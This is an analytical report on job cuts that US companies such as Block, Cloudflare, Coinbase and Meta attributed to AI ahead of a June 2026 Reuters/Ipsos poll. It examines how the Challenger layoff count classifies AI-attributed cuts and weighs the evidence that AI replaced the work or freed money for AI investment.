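# AI-attributed layoffs at major US companies before the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos jobs poll

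## The poll, the job cuts and how they were counted

On 10 June 2026, Reuters reported in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) that 53% of Americans worried that artificial intelligence (AI) could put them or someone in their household out of work. The polling firm Ipsos had interviewed 4,531 adults for the poll between 3 and 8 June. Reuters wrote that the poll "followed a wave of AI-related job cuts by major companies" and gave one example, the software firm Intuit, which had told staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its workforce worldwide.

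Starting in October 2025, a series of large US employers, many of them technology companies, announced job cuts that they or the press connected with AI. In some cases, the chief executive made the connection in a letter to shareholders. In others, reporters made it after noticing that a company was dismissing thousands of people while spending billions on data centres. The technology was still new to most of the public. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and by 2026 companies were buying tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which helps programmers write software.

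The word "followed" gives only the order of events. Reuters did not claim that AI caused the cuts or that the cuts caused the worry. Each claim needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other. Companies might really have replaced staff with software while the public's worry came from somewhere else, or was just as high before the first announcement. And people who read "AI" in a layoff notice may start to fear for their own jobs even if the notice was misleading. Reuters also noted that US job gains had been strong in recent months and that it remained to be seen whether the overall job market would suffer.

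### What employers mean when they name AI

An AI-attributed job cut is an announced cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Employers who name AI do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some companies say they are cutting jobs because AI tools now let fewer people do the same work. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, made this argument in a February 2026 letter to shareholders, which AP quoted in its list of AI-linked layoffs. He wrote that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building "can do more and do it better".

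Others say they cut jobs to free money or posts for building AI, whether or not AI does the lost work. Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, described companies repurposing money they once spent on workers. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, said in its *Challenger Report* (2026) for April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing individual jobs.

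The difference may matter little to the person who loses the job, but it affects what the cut shows about AI. A cut in which AI truly replaces workers is some evidence of what the technology can do. An investment cut mostly reflects the cost of chips, data centres and AI specialists, and a company could make one even if its AI tools had not yet saved anyone an hour of work.

The third possibility is AI washing, in which an employer blames AI for cuts made for other reasons, such as earlier over-hiring or weak sales. The motive would be to raise the share price. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading the morning after its announcement. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reports that shares in the shoe maker Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a turn to AI. Both cases show what a company might gain by misdescribing a layoff,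 but neither proves that any company did so.

Companies have not always had an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI. In February 2024, Andy Challenger told Fortune (2024) that his firm was "certainly undercounting" AI job losses, because any company that mentioned AI drew a month of headlines it would rather avoid. Two years later, in the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for January, he said the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention" AI. If both remarks were right, some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts since 2024 came from companies becoming more willing to admit that AI was the cause, or more eager to claim it was.

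### The main announcements

Most of the entries below come from Reuters' *Factbox* (2026) of 21 May, a running list of AI-linked layoffs announced around the world since October 2025. They exclude foreign companies on the list, such as the banks HSBC and Standard Chartered. Amazon's first round, which is missing from the list, comes from Fortune (2025), and the cut at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase comes from CFO Dive (2026). Company statements take precedence where they differ from the list. They include Amazon's January memo to staff (Amazon, 2026) and Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which gives the company's headcount. Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026) gives the share for Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division.

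| Announced | Company | Jobs | Share of workforce | Reason in a phrase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Amazon | 14,000 | about 4% of corporate staff | reorganisation, with AI as context | Fortune |
| October 2025 | Meta, AI division | about 600 | not given | smaller AI division | Reuters |
| November 2025 | HP | 4,000 to 6,000 by end of 2028 | not given | AI and streamlining | Reuters |
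| January 2026 | Amazon | 16,000 | about 5% of corporate staff | fewer layers, less bureaucracy | Amazon |
| January 2026 | Dow | 4,500 | 13% | AI and automation | Reuters |
| January 2026 | Meta, Reality Labs | over 1,000 | 10% of the division | from the metaverse to AI devices | Axios |
| January 2026 | Autodesk | about 1,000 | 7% | shift towards cloud and AI | Reuters |
| January 2026 | Nike | 775 | not given | profit and automation | Reuters |
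| January 2026 | Pinterest | not given | under 15% | resources moved to AI | AP |
| February 2026 | Block | over 4,000 | about 40% | smaller teams using AI tools | Block |
| April 2026 | Snap | about 1,000 | not given | more use of AI, streamlining | Reuters |
| April 2026 | Meta | about 8,000 | 10% | efficiency, room for investment | AP |
| May 2026 | Coinbase | not given | 14% | faster work with AI, in part | CFO Dive |
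| May 2026 | Cisco | under 4,000 | under 5% | investment moved towards AI | CFO Dive |
| May 2026 | Intuit | about 3,000 | 17% | streamlining, focus on AI | Reuters |
| May 2026 | Cloudflare | over 1,100 | not given | AI adoption | Reuters |
| May 2026 | Freshworks | about 500 | not given | automation and AI adoption | Reuters |

The 5% figure for Amazon's January round is calculated from the 350,000 corporate employees that Fortune reported in October. The Reuters list of 21 May still included a March entry saying that Meta could cut its workforce by 20%. In April, Meta announced a 10% cut, and according to Chapman it would also leave about 6,000 other posts unfilled.

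Amazon's January cut is the largest entry and the most doubtful. Reuters described it as an AI- and efficiency-driven overhaul, but in her memo to staff, Amazon executive Beth Galetti wrote of reducing layers, increasing ownership and removing bureaucracy, and did not mention AI. CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs* reports that in her October memo she called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet. On a strict definition, only the October round could arguably count as AI-attributed.

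Amazon's two rounds and Meta's April cut account for 38,000 of the roughly 64,000 jobs in the entries that state a number, or nearly three in five. AP placed both companies among those that had perhaps not explicitly tied their recent layoffs to AI, so the total depends heavily on whether they are included. Not all of the jobs are American. Intuit's 17% and HP's 4,000 to 6,000 are worldwide figures, and Amazon's memo refers to different timing for staff in other countries. Block's letter said that people were "being asked to leave or entering into consultation", and the second phrase suggests jobs in countries where employers must by law consult staff before dismissing them.

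Trackers of AI layoffs differ on whose attribution they accept. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes every technology layoff that either the company or the press attributed to AI, with a separate allowance for firms responding to AI's disruption of their market. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) includes a company only if the company itself attributed layoffs to AI. Amazon's January round could be included in the first list based on press coverage alone, but the second would require support from some other company statement.

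### How the Challenger count works

Journalists most often quote the Challenger count, a monthly tally of the job cuts that US-based employers announce, sorted by stated reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, as CFO Dive explained in July 2025. They note each plan's size, industry, location and stated reason. The *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) records nearly 450 separate plans for that month.

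The firm counts each job cut under only one reason. It does not state this rule, but in *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) the May entries for AI, closings, restructuring, bankruptcy and eleven other headings add up to exactly the month's total. Yet AP found that AI is rarely the only reason a company gives. When a memo mentions AI, slow demand and a surplus of managers, somebody has to choose one, and the monthly reports contain no rule for choosing. The count may therefore be too high, if it includes cuts where AI was one of several motives, or too low, if companies that had automated the work wrote "restructuring".

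In 2024, Fortune described the AI category as covering both cuts that freed resources for hiring people with AI experience and cuts where AI had taken over tasks. The count therefore cannot show how many employers said that AI was now doing the work.

CME Group (2026), the futures exchange operator, publishes a guide to the series that lists further limits:

- An announced cut may remove a vacant or planned post, so that nobody leaves.
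- The tally does not separate layoffs from attrition, in which a company declines to replace people who go of their own accord.
- A plan may take effect at once or over a long period, and some cuts never happen.
- Jobs that disappear in small batches do not enter the count at all.

The location data are also imprecise. The firm assigns a plan to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement names, so a California company's worldwide cuts can be counted as cuts in California. Cuts can also be counted in a different month from the one in which they happened. The *Challenger Report* (2026) for March attributes that month's technology total mainly to a workforce reduction at the computer maker Dell that appeared in its annual filing. Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs in the same month but had released no total.

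The count is still useful because it consistently records what employers announce, appears within days of the month's end, and covers something no official statistic does, which is whether employers mentioned AI when announcing layoffs. But it will also change if companies start to describe their layoffs differently, even if what they do stays the same.

### The figures up to May 2026

Employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026, the most for any May since 2020. They attributed 38,579 of these cuts, or 40%, to AI, the most in any month since the category began. AI was the leading reason for the third month in a row. From January to May, employers attributed 87,714 cuts to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas published these numbers on 4 June, the second day of interviewing for the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

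| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |

The November figure is the 2025 total minus the 48,414 cuts recorded up to October and the 142 that *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives for December. October alone accounted for more than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts, but by December there were almost none. The total for the eight months is about 125,000.

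AI's share of job cuts appears to climb steadily from January to May 2026, but the low starting point depends on very few companies. The firm's February report, *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February* (2026), gives 4,680 AI-attributed cuts, which matches the total of 12,304 for January and February minus January's 7,624. Block announced over 4,000 layoffs on 26 February. If the researchers attributed 4,000 of them to AI, Block accounts for 85% of the month's AI figure, and all other US employers account for about 680 jobs. Without those 4,000 cuts, AI's share of February's total would have been 1.5% instead of 10%.

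The report does not name Block, so this is an estimate of what the company could account for. It is consistent with CFO Dive (2026), which named Block among the firms behind that winter's rise in technology layoffs. The separate financial technology category also shows only 110 cuts in February, so Block's must be counted elsewhere. If the researchers left out staff abroad, Block's share would be somewhat smaller.

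January's AI share depends heavily on how Amazon's 16,000 cuts are classified. They are more than double the 7,624 cuts the firm attributed to AI that month, so it must have counted most of them under another reason. Andy Challenger said at the time that Amazon's cuts appeared to owe more to over-hiring and surplus organizational layers than to AI. Dow, which did cite AI, could account for 4,500 of the 7,624. If the firm had treated Amazon's cuts as AI-linked, as Reuters did, January's share would have been 22%, about three times the published share, and the rise to 25% in March would have looked small. Amazon's memo supports the firm's choice.

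No single company could account for May's record 38,579 AI-attributed cuts. Cisco, Intuit, Cloudflare and Freshworks together announced about 8,600 cuts that month, and Coinbase announced that it would cut 14% of its workforce. Even if the researchers counted Meta's 8,000 layoffs in May, when they were due to start, more than half of the record would have to come from other employers. The report says employers cited AI for most of the 5,731 cuts in financial technology, but names no companies. An outsider can reconstruct most of February's figure from one press release, but not May's. The monthly number is also volatile. Total announced cuts fell by more than half in June, to 45,849, according to *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026).

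A change in labels slightly exaggerates the increase from 2025. That year the firm also recorded 20,219 cuts under "technological update", a heading it marked as possibly AI. In the first half of 2025 it recorded only 75 cuts explicitly attributed to AI, and Andy Challenger told CFO Dive he suspected that the vaguer category included some AI cuts. Counting all 20,219 as AI cuts would raise the 2025 total to about 75,000, still below the total for the first five months of 2026.

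Total job cuts fell while the AI figure rose. Employers announced 397,755 cuts from January to May 2026, 43% fewer than the 696,309 in the same months of 2025. Federal workforce reductions had raised the 2025 total, and government employers of all kinds accounted for 284,827 of those cuts. Excluding government cuts from both years, the 2026 total is about 7% lower. The overall 2026 total is close to the 385,859 cuts announced by the end of May 2024.

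The comparison with 2024 is more telling. From January to May, employers attributed at least 70,000 more cuts to AI in 2026 than in 2024, while cuts for all other reasons fell by at least 59,000. These minimums assume that all of the roughly 17,000 cuts attributed to AI in 2023 and 2024 came between January and May 2024. On that assumption, cuts for other reasons fell from 369,000 in those months of 2024 to 310,000 in the same months of 2026. Other pressures on employers may have eased just as AI began to eliminate jobs, or companies may have attributed to AI layoffs that they would once have called restructuring or cost-cutting.

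## Companies that said AI now does the work

On 26 February 2026, Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, told shareholders that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to about 6,000 because software had changed how many people it needed. Stephen Innes, an analyst at SPI Asset Management quoted by Kurtenbach, said that, unlike Block, some other large employers had played down the link between their cuts and AI.

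Block said it cut jobs because fewer people can do the same work with AI. The full argument has three steps: AI tools take over tasks that employees used to do, those tasks add up to whole jobs, and a smaller company with better tools needs fewer layers of management. An employer could be right about the first step and wrong about the other two, and most of the figures employers published concern the first.

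### Block's smaller teams

In his letter to shareholders, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools", his term for AI software, had changed what it means to build and run a company, and that their capabilities were growing faster every week. Banking Dive also quotes his post on X, where he credited the tools together with "smaller and flatter teams", so his argument covered managers as well as their staff. He told analysts he had wanted to get ahead of the change. He also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year, by February 2027.

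Dorsey denied that Block was in trouble, and the results the company released the same day mostly support him. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service, rose 24% from a year earlier to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue rose only 3.6%. Net income fell from $1.95 billion to $116 million, although bitcoin and tax accounting affected that figure.

Block's growth helps his case, because lost business doesn't explain why the company dismissed two in five of its staff. But Block earned its higher profit with more than 10,000 employees, so the result doesn't show that 6,000 would have earned as much. Much of the growth came from Cash App, where the volume of short-term loans more than tripled.

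Dorsey offered no measure of the work that AI had taken over. Banking Dive cites an example of AI in use from his letter, a Square feature that advises sellers on menus and staffing. This customer product shows that Block can build AI software, but not that the software does the work of 4,000 employees. Dorsey also wrote of tools that Block was still building. Its executives raised their revenue and profit forecasts for 2026 after accounting for lower labour costs, but did not do the same for later years. Chief financial officer Amrita Ahuja said Block would keep hiring senior AI engineers and building its AI infrastructure, so the cut also freed money for AI, even though Dorsey justified it by what smaller teams could do.

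### Cloudflare and the "measurers"

Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, announced on 7 May 2026 that it would dismiss more than 1,100 people, about a fifth of its roughly 5,500 staff. The same afternoon it reported quarterly revenue of $639.8 million, up 34% from a year earlier. In an email to staff titled *Building for the future*, co-founders Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn wrote that Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months. Employees in engineering, human resources, finance and marketing were running thousands of sessions a day with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Prince and Zatlyn wrote that the layoffs were "not a cost-cutting exercise".

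Prince, the chief executive, said on Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had used AI cautiously until November 2025, when it began to see employees who were two, ten or even a hundred times as productive as before. By May, 97% of research and development staff used AI coding tools, and AI agents reviewed everything those staff contributed to the company's live software.

All this shows that Cloudflare used a great deal of AI, but not how much work its employees no longer had to do. A rise of 600% means seven times the earlier level, but Prince and Zatlyn gave neither that level nor the unit, which could be sessions, words processed or money spent. In a usage count, a session that closes the quarterly accounts also counts much the same as one that drafts an unread email. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* similarly objects that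 Cloudflare offered no hard evidence that AI had taken over the work of 1,100 people. Prince's range of "2, 10, even 100 times" is too wide to work out a staffing level from.

Another reason the coding figures are weak evidence is that Cloudflare kept most of its programmers. The Stack's *Cloudflare cuts 1100 jobs, cites 600% increase in AI use* quotes a post on X in which Prince wrote that the layoffs affected very few engineers or customer-facing salespeople. When an analyst on the call asked why Cloudflare was acting now, Prince replied that the people who write code and talk to customers had become much more productive, and that many of the roles supporting them would not drive companies in future. Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, said the cuts affected every function and region but few salespeople with individual sales targets.

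Two weeks later, Prince (2026) gave a fuller account in *How I Choose Which Cloudflare Employees to Replace With AI*, an opinion article for the Wall Street Journal. He sorted employees into three groups drawn from Peter Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management*. Builders create the product, sellers sell it, and measurers track and control what the company does. Prince wrote that the "vast majority" of the people he had laid off were measurers. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’*, measurers work in internal audit, finance, legal, compliance, operations, middle management and revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income). Prince thought the marketing department was full of measurers too.

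He argued that Cloudflare needed fewer managers because AI lets each remaining one oversee more people. He said the company had merged its operations teams into a single group that uses AI for specialist knowledge. It had also consolidated and automated finance, and was closing its books faster. Internal auditors used to examine a handful of business risks each quarter, and Cloudflare was moving to a system in which AI checks every risk continuously.

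Prince also had to explain why engineers, whose productivity had risen most visibly, kept their jobs. He wrote that if AI makes an engineer ten times as productive, he will hire as many as he can find. A company that sells software can use ten times as much of it, but gains little from ten times as many compliance reports. The argument would fail without this difference in demand, because AI's capabilities alone don't single out the measurers. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) cites an Anthropic study which found that AI could in theory complete most of the tasks in finance, legal and management roles, as well as most of those done by engineers and sales representatives.

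No other company in the wave explained in such detail its claim that AI could replace the staff it dismissed. Prince named the functions affected, described how they had changed and explained why one group lost jobs when another did not. But "measurer" covers almost everyone who neither builds nor sells, so saying that most of those dismissed were measurers adds little to saying that Cloudflare spared its engineers and salespeople. The audit example describes more auditing than Cloudflare did before, under a system it was still introducing two weeks after the cuts. Published accounts of the article give no figures for the hours of work AI saved or the jobs it replaced in any department.

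Cloudflare's denial that it was cutting costs is fairly convincing for 2026 but less so for later years. Departing staff receive the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of 2026, and Seifert expected severance and other restructuring charges of $140 million to $150 million, so the company would save little at first. Prince guessed that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. But Seifert told investors that efficiency would grow faster than revenue, and The Stack reports that Cloudflare lost $22.9 million in the quarter under standard accounting rules. When an analyst asked how far the layoffs would offset spending on AI tools, Prince replied that those costs had probably risen less than at some other companies and explained how Cloudflare held them down. He did not say whether the layoffs would help pay for them.

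### Coinbase's two reasons

Coinbase announced its 14% staff cut two days before Cloudflare announced its own. The Coinbase cut affected about 680 people, according to *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026) in The Block, a cryptocurrency news site unrelated to Dorsey's company, Block.

Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave two simultaneous causes for the layoffs, a down market and AI. In his email to employees, which Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) reproduces, he began with the market, which he said meant Coinbase had to adjust its costs. He then wrote that over the past year he had watched engineers use AI to finish in days what used to take a team weeks, and that non-technical teams were now releasing working software.

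Fortune (2026) judged that the downturn was only part of the reason for the layoffs, and that Coinbase mainly wanted a flatter, faster organisation with AI at the forefront. Armstrong did give more space to the new structure than to the market. He planned to limit the company to five layers below its top executives, give some managers 15 or more direct reports, and abolish "pure managers", who supervise but do no other work. Coinbase would also try one-person teams, in which one employee would direct AI agents and combine the jobs of engineer, designer and product manager.

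But the new structure also served the first reason, since Armstrong wrote that fewer layers would make Coinbase cheaper to run in good markets and bad. He did not say how many job losses came from each reason, so an outsider cannot tell how many people Coinbase would have dismissed in a rising market. He acknowledged that the layoffs were partly a cost cut when he wrote that the company was "not just reducing headcount and cutting costs". Prince and Zatlyn would reject that description two days later.

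He based the AI half of the argument on what he had seen himself. As chief executive, he was well placed to notice that projects were finishing sooner, but he did not say how many projects he meant or compare their quality. Faster engineering also does not explain cuts elsewhere in the company.

### Shorter explanations from five other employers

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, announced about 1,000 layoffs on 15 April, including 16% of its full-time staff, and closed more than 300 vacancies. In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, chief executive Evan Spiegel (2026) told employees that AI was reducing repetitive work and that "small squads" using AI had already made progress on the advertising platform and on Snapchat+, its subscription service. He also promised to cut annual costs by more than $500 million and set out a clearer path to profit.

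TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* reports three figures that Snap published to support the claim about AI: AI generated more than 65% of its new code, answered over 1 million support questions a month and flagged more than 7,500 software bugs. The Next Web (2026) reports that product and partnerships teams took most of the cuts, but none of the three figures measures partnerships work. Quartr's *Snap (SNAP) Investor presentation summary* (2026) describes the support agents as a way to free teams for higher-value work, which would mean the teams still had work to do.

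Freshworks, a business software company, said on 5 May that it would cut about 500 of its roughly 4,500 jobs, or 11%. Chief executive Dennis Woodside said that AI wrote over half of the company's code and that automation had reduced "rote work" (Quartz, 2026). Rooprai reported for Reuters that AI was only part of the reason for the cuts. Woodside also expected savings from automation, merging sales teams and removing layers of management, and planned to reinvest them in one of the company's product lines.

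HP announced its plan earlier than the others and spread it over a longer period. On HP's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (25 November 2025), chief executive Enrique Lores said the computer maker would use AI in product development, customer support and internal operations. He expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs and save about $1 billion a year by the end of the three-year plan. Entrepreneur's *HP Says It’s Cutting Thousands of Jobs Due to AI* puts HP's workforce at 58,000, so the plan would cut 7% to 10% of it. Business Chief's *How HP's AI-Driven Transformation Leads 4,000 Job Losses* reports that HP had run AI pilots for two years and that Lores presented the layoffs as a strategic shift, more than simple cost-cutting.

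On the call, though, he listed the AI programme among the ways to offset the rising price of memory chips, along with cheaper suppliers and higher prices for customers. As evidence that AI was working, he cited a 16% rise in productivity among teams with AI PCs, which HP sells, but he did not explain how HP had measured it. The $1 billion is a forecast, and much of it may come from the job cuts alone. Divided among the 4,000 to 6,000 jobs to be cut, it comes to between $167,000 and $250,000 a job.

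On 5 May 2026, several news outlets reported that PayPal, the payments company Lores has led since March, planned to cut about 20% of its workforce over two to three years. American Banker's *PayPal reports first earnings under new CEO* calculates this as about 4,760 of 23,800 jobs and adds that PayPal declined to comment. heise's *PayPal* traces the figure to an insider who spoke to Bloomberg. Because PayPal had not confirmed the cut, it does not yet count as AI-attributed. Jamie Miller, PayPal's chief financial and operating officer, told investors that the company would speed up its use of AI and automation in operations and technology. She expected this to bring "meaningful internal efficiencies" in the future, but she also spoke of eliminating duplicate work as the company reorganised.

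The chemicals maker Dow gave the least detail about AI's role. Dow (2026) announced on 29 January that it would cut about 4,500 roles from a workforce of some 34,600, as part of a plan to raise operating earnings by at least $2 billion, "in part by utilizing AI and automation". It did not name any task that AI had taken over, and although it expected two thirds of the improvement to come from productivity, it did not say how much of that would come from AI. Its chief executive, Jim Fitterling, also referred to a prolonged trough in the industry. Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026) reported that Dow expected lower first-quarter revenue than analysts did. Weak demand would be a sufficient reason for layoffs even without AI.

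### From tasks to posts

There is now little doubt about the first step of the argument. Companies in quite different businesses reported that AI was writing code, reviewing it and answering customers, and several dated the change to the previous year. The second step is harder to establish, and the best evidence for it comes from a job cut shortly before the wave began.

In an interview published at the end of August 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said he had cut his customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents had handled 1.5 million customer conversations, that human staff had handled about as many, and that customers had given the two nearly identical satisfaction scores. *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’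 So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) adds that Salesforce's support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of the year.

The AI agents took half of the conversations, and the number of support staff fell by 44%, which is roughly what one would expect if customers asked for help about as often as before. None of the later announcements combined a count of the same work done by people and by AI with a comparison of quality and a staffing figure for the same department.

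The comparison still leaves room for doubt. The AI agents handled half of the conversations, but if those were mostly easy questions, they did less than half of the work. Costs fell by much less than staff numbers, perhaps because some staff left late in the year or because the AI was expensive to run. According to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, Benioff said he had been able to "rebalance" his headcount, so some of the 4,000 may have moved to other jobs in the company. He was also advertising Agentforce, the product the agents run on, which Salesforce sells to other businesses.

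The claim that AI now does the work fits customer support unusually well, because each question is a separate task, a company can count the questions, and answering them takes up much of an employee's day. Most office jobs are harder to divide into separate tasks. Programmers, for example, also decide what to build, test it and repair it when it fails. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's week and AI halves that time. The programmer gains 15% of the week, and a team of 100 could in principle do its old work with 85 people. That would require the company to redistribute the remaining tasks and to want no more software than before. Snap's 65% and Freshworks' "over half" are therefore poor guides to how many programmers either company could do without, while Prince wanted more programmers.

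The table compares what each company offered in support of the first two steps.

| Company | Evidence that AI does some of the tasks | Evidence that those tasks add up to the posts cut |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 1.5 million conversations, similar satisfaction scores | support staff down 44%, support costs down 17% |
| Cloudflare | AI use up 600%, AI review of all new code | an account of which functions changed, without hours or posts |
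| Snap | 65% of new code, 1 million support questions a month | none, and most cuts fell on other teams |
| Freshworks | over half of code | none |
| HP | 16% productivity gain among teams with AI PCs | a savings forecast |
| Coinbase | Armstrong's account of faster engineering | none |
| Block | Dorsey's account of smaller teams | none |
| PayPal | expected efficiencies | none, and no confirmed cut |
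| Dow | none | none |

### Fewer layers of management

Block, Cloudflare, Coinbase and Freshworks all wanted fewer managers or flatter teams. AI could make this possible by removing jobs at the bottom of a company, which leaves fewer people to manage, or by tracking work and helping with evaluations, which lets each manager supervise more people. Prince made the second argument, but accounts of his article do not give the number of people a Cloudflare manager supervised before or after the cuts.

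Armstrong did give numbers, but they are targets. Coinbase could have met the limit of five layers without AI, since the roughly 4,200 employees it would have after the layoffs fit easily into five layers if each manager has six direct reports. Fifteen reports is a much heavier load, especially as Armstrong also expected managers to do the same kind of work as their teams. If AI makes that load bearable, the evidence would be in how managers spend their time, for example in fewer hours of meetings and performance reviews per report. Armstrong's examples were about how fast his teams produced software.

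## Companies that cut jobs to invest in AI

A company that cuts jobs to invest in AI may assign the work to remaining employees or stop doing it, rather than use software to do it.

Some companies cut jobs to help pay for AI. Others want different skills, so they dismiss some workers and hire others, and their wage bill may hardly change. Many announcements mention both reasons.

A payroll cut far too small to pay for a data centre can still offset much of the data centre's effect on profit in a given year. A company pays for servers upfront but deducts their cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years it uses them. Wages mostly reduce profit in the year the company pays them.

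### Meta's layoffs and transfers

On 23 April 2026, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff that the company would lay off about 10% of them, some 8,000 people, on 20 May and close about 6,000 open posts. Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) reproduces her memo, which she sent early because the news had leaked. She wrote that the cuts were meant to run Meta more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making".

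Gale did not name those investments, and the memo does not mention AI. Fortune (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, took the phrase to mean Meta's AI spending. That is the natural reading, because no other Meta expense had grown nearly as much. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) notes that the company had also lost two court cases, but the larger possible penalty was $375 million. Meta was already shrinking its other expensive project, the virtual-reality division Reality Labs, where it laid off about 700 people the same month.

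On 18 May, two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that 7,000 of them would move to new groups working on AI products. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes her as saying the new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", and would make Meta more productive.

Many of these transfers were compulsory. According to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta began moving hundreds of people into a team called Applied AI and Engineering earlier in May. Managers had to tell them that they could not refuse, and some staff called the process a "Draft". Joining the team protected them from the layoffs. It had around 2,000 members, with about 50 reporting to each manager.

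Meta's layoff emails began to arrive at 4 a.m. in Singapore on 20 May. Engineering and product teams were affected most, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. Within a few days, Meta had taken about 15,000 people, nearly a fifth of its staff, off their existing jobs. Almost half of them were to build AI.

The transfers are better evidence than the memo's wording that Meta cut jobs to invest in AI, since they show it moving people as well as money into AI. But Gale's remark about smaller teams resembles Block's February argument that fewer people could now do the work. Applied AI and Engineering was also going to build AI tools from data Meta gathered by tracking its employees. Those tools might eventually replace staff, but in May Meta was still assembling the team to build them.

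### Meta's payroll and its capital spending

On 29 April, six days after the memo, Meta (2026) raised its forecast of capital spending for the year by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Meta attributed the increase mainly to component prices. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, told investors that the company had "continued to underestimate our compute needs" (Fortune, 2026).

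Meta's quarterly results allow a low and a high estimate of average pay, which they do not report directly. In the first three months of 2026, Meta recorded $6.03 billion in share-based pay, the cost of the stock it gives employees. At that rate, stock costs about $309,000 a year for each of its 77,986 employees. The true cost per employee must be higher, because this leaves out salaries, bonuses and benefits. The high estimate counts all of Meta's costs, including data centres and marketing, which came to $33.4 billion for the quarter, or $1.7 million a year per employee.

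The middle row of the table assumes salary, bonus and benefits together cost as much as the stock. All three rows assume the 8,000 employees cost as much on average as the others, and compare their cost with $135 billion, the midpoint of the forecast.

| Assumption | Yearly cost per employee | Yearly cost of 8,000 employees | Share of 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only (too low) | $309,000 | $2.5 billion | 1.8% |
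| Stock, plus the same again for other pay | $619,000 | $5.0 billion | 3.7% |
| All of Meta's costs (too high) | $1.7 million | $13.7 billion | 10.2% |

The layoffs therefore cannot have paid for more than a small part of Meta's AI programme. On the middle assumption, dismissing its entire staff would cover little more than a third of the year's capital spending. In April, Meta raised its capital spending forecast by $10 billion, about twice the annual cost of the 8,000 employees it laid off. If Meta would otherwise have filled the 6,000 open posts at the same cost per employee, closing them would raise the annual saving to about $8.7 billion, or 6.4% of capital spending.

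The saving in 2026 is even smaller because Meta gives laid-off American staff 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service. For someone who had worked there for four years, that covers 24 of the 32 weeks left in the year after 20 May.

Meta also had larger sources of cash than the job cuts. It spent $12.8 billion on share buybacks in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing in the first quarter of 2026. Pausing buybacks saved more in those three months than the 8,000 employees cost in a year, based on the middle estimate. Reality Labs lost $4.0 billion in the same quarter. At the end of March, Meta held $81.2 billion in cash and securities.

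Still, Meta had reasons to watch its costs. It had spent $19.8 billion of its capital budget by the end of March, which left an average of $35 billion to $42 billion for each remaining quarter. Its operations generated $32.2 billion in cash in the first quarter, so unless that figure rose, Meta would be spending more on data centres and equipment than its business brought in. MarketBeat (2026) reports that Meta's contractual commitments grew by $107 billion in the quarter. Much of its spending was therefore becoming hard to reverse, but payroll was among the costs it could still reduce.

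Gale's word "offset" is easier to defend if she was thinking of profit. Meta's depreciation was $2.1 billion higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, or about $8.4 billion at a yearly rate. A saving of $2.5 billion to $5 billion would cancel 30% to 60% of that increase. That share would shrink as new data centres open and depreciation grows, so Meta would need further cuts to keep pace.

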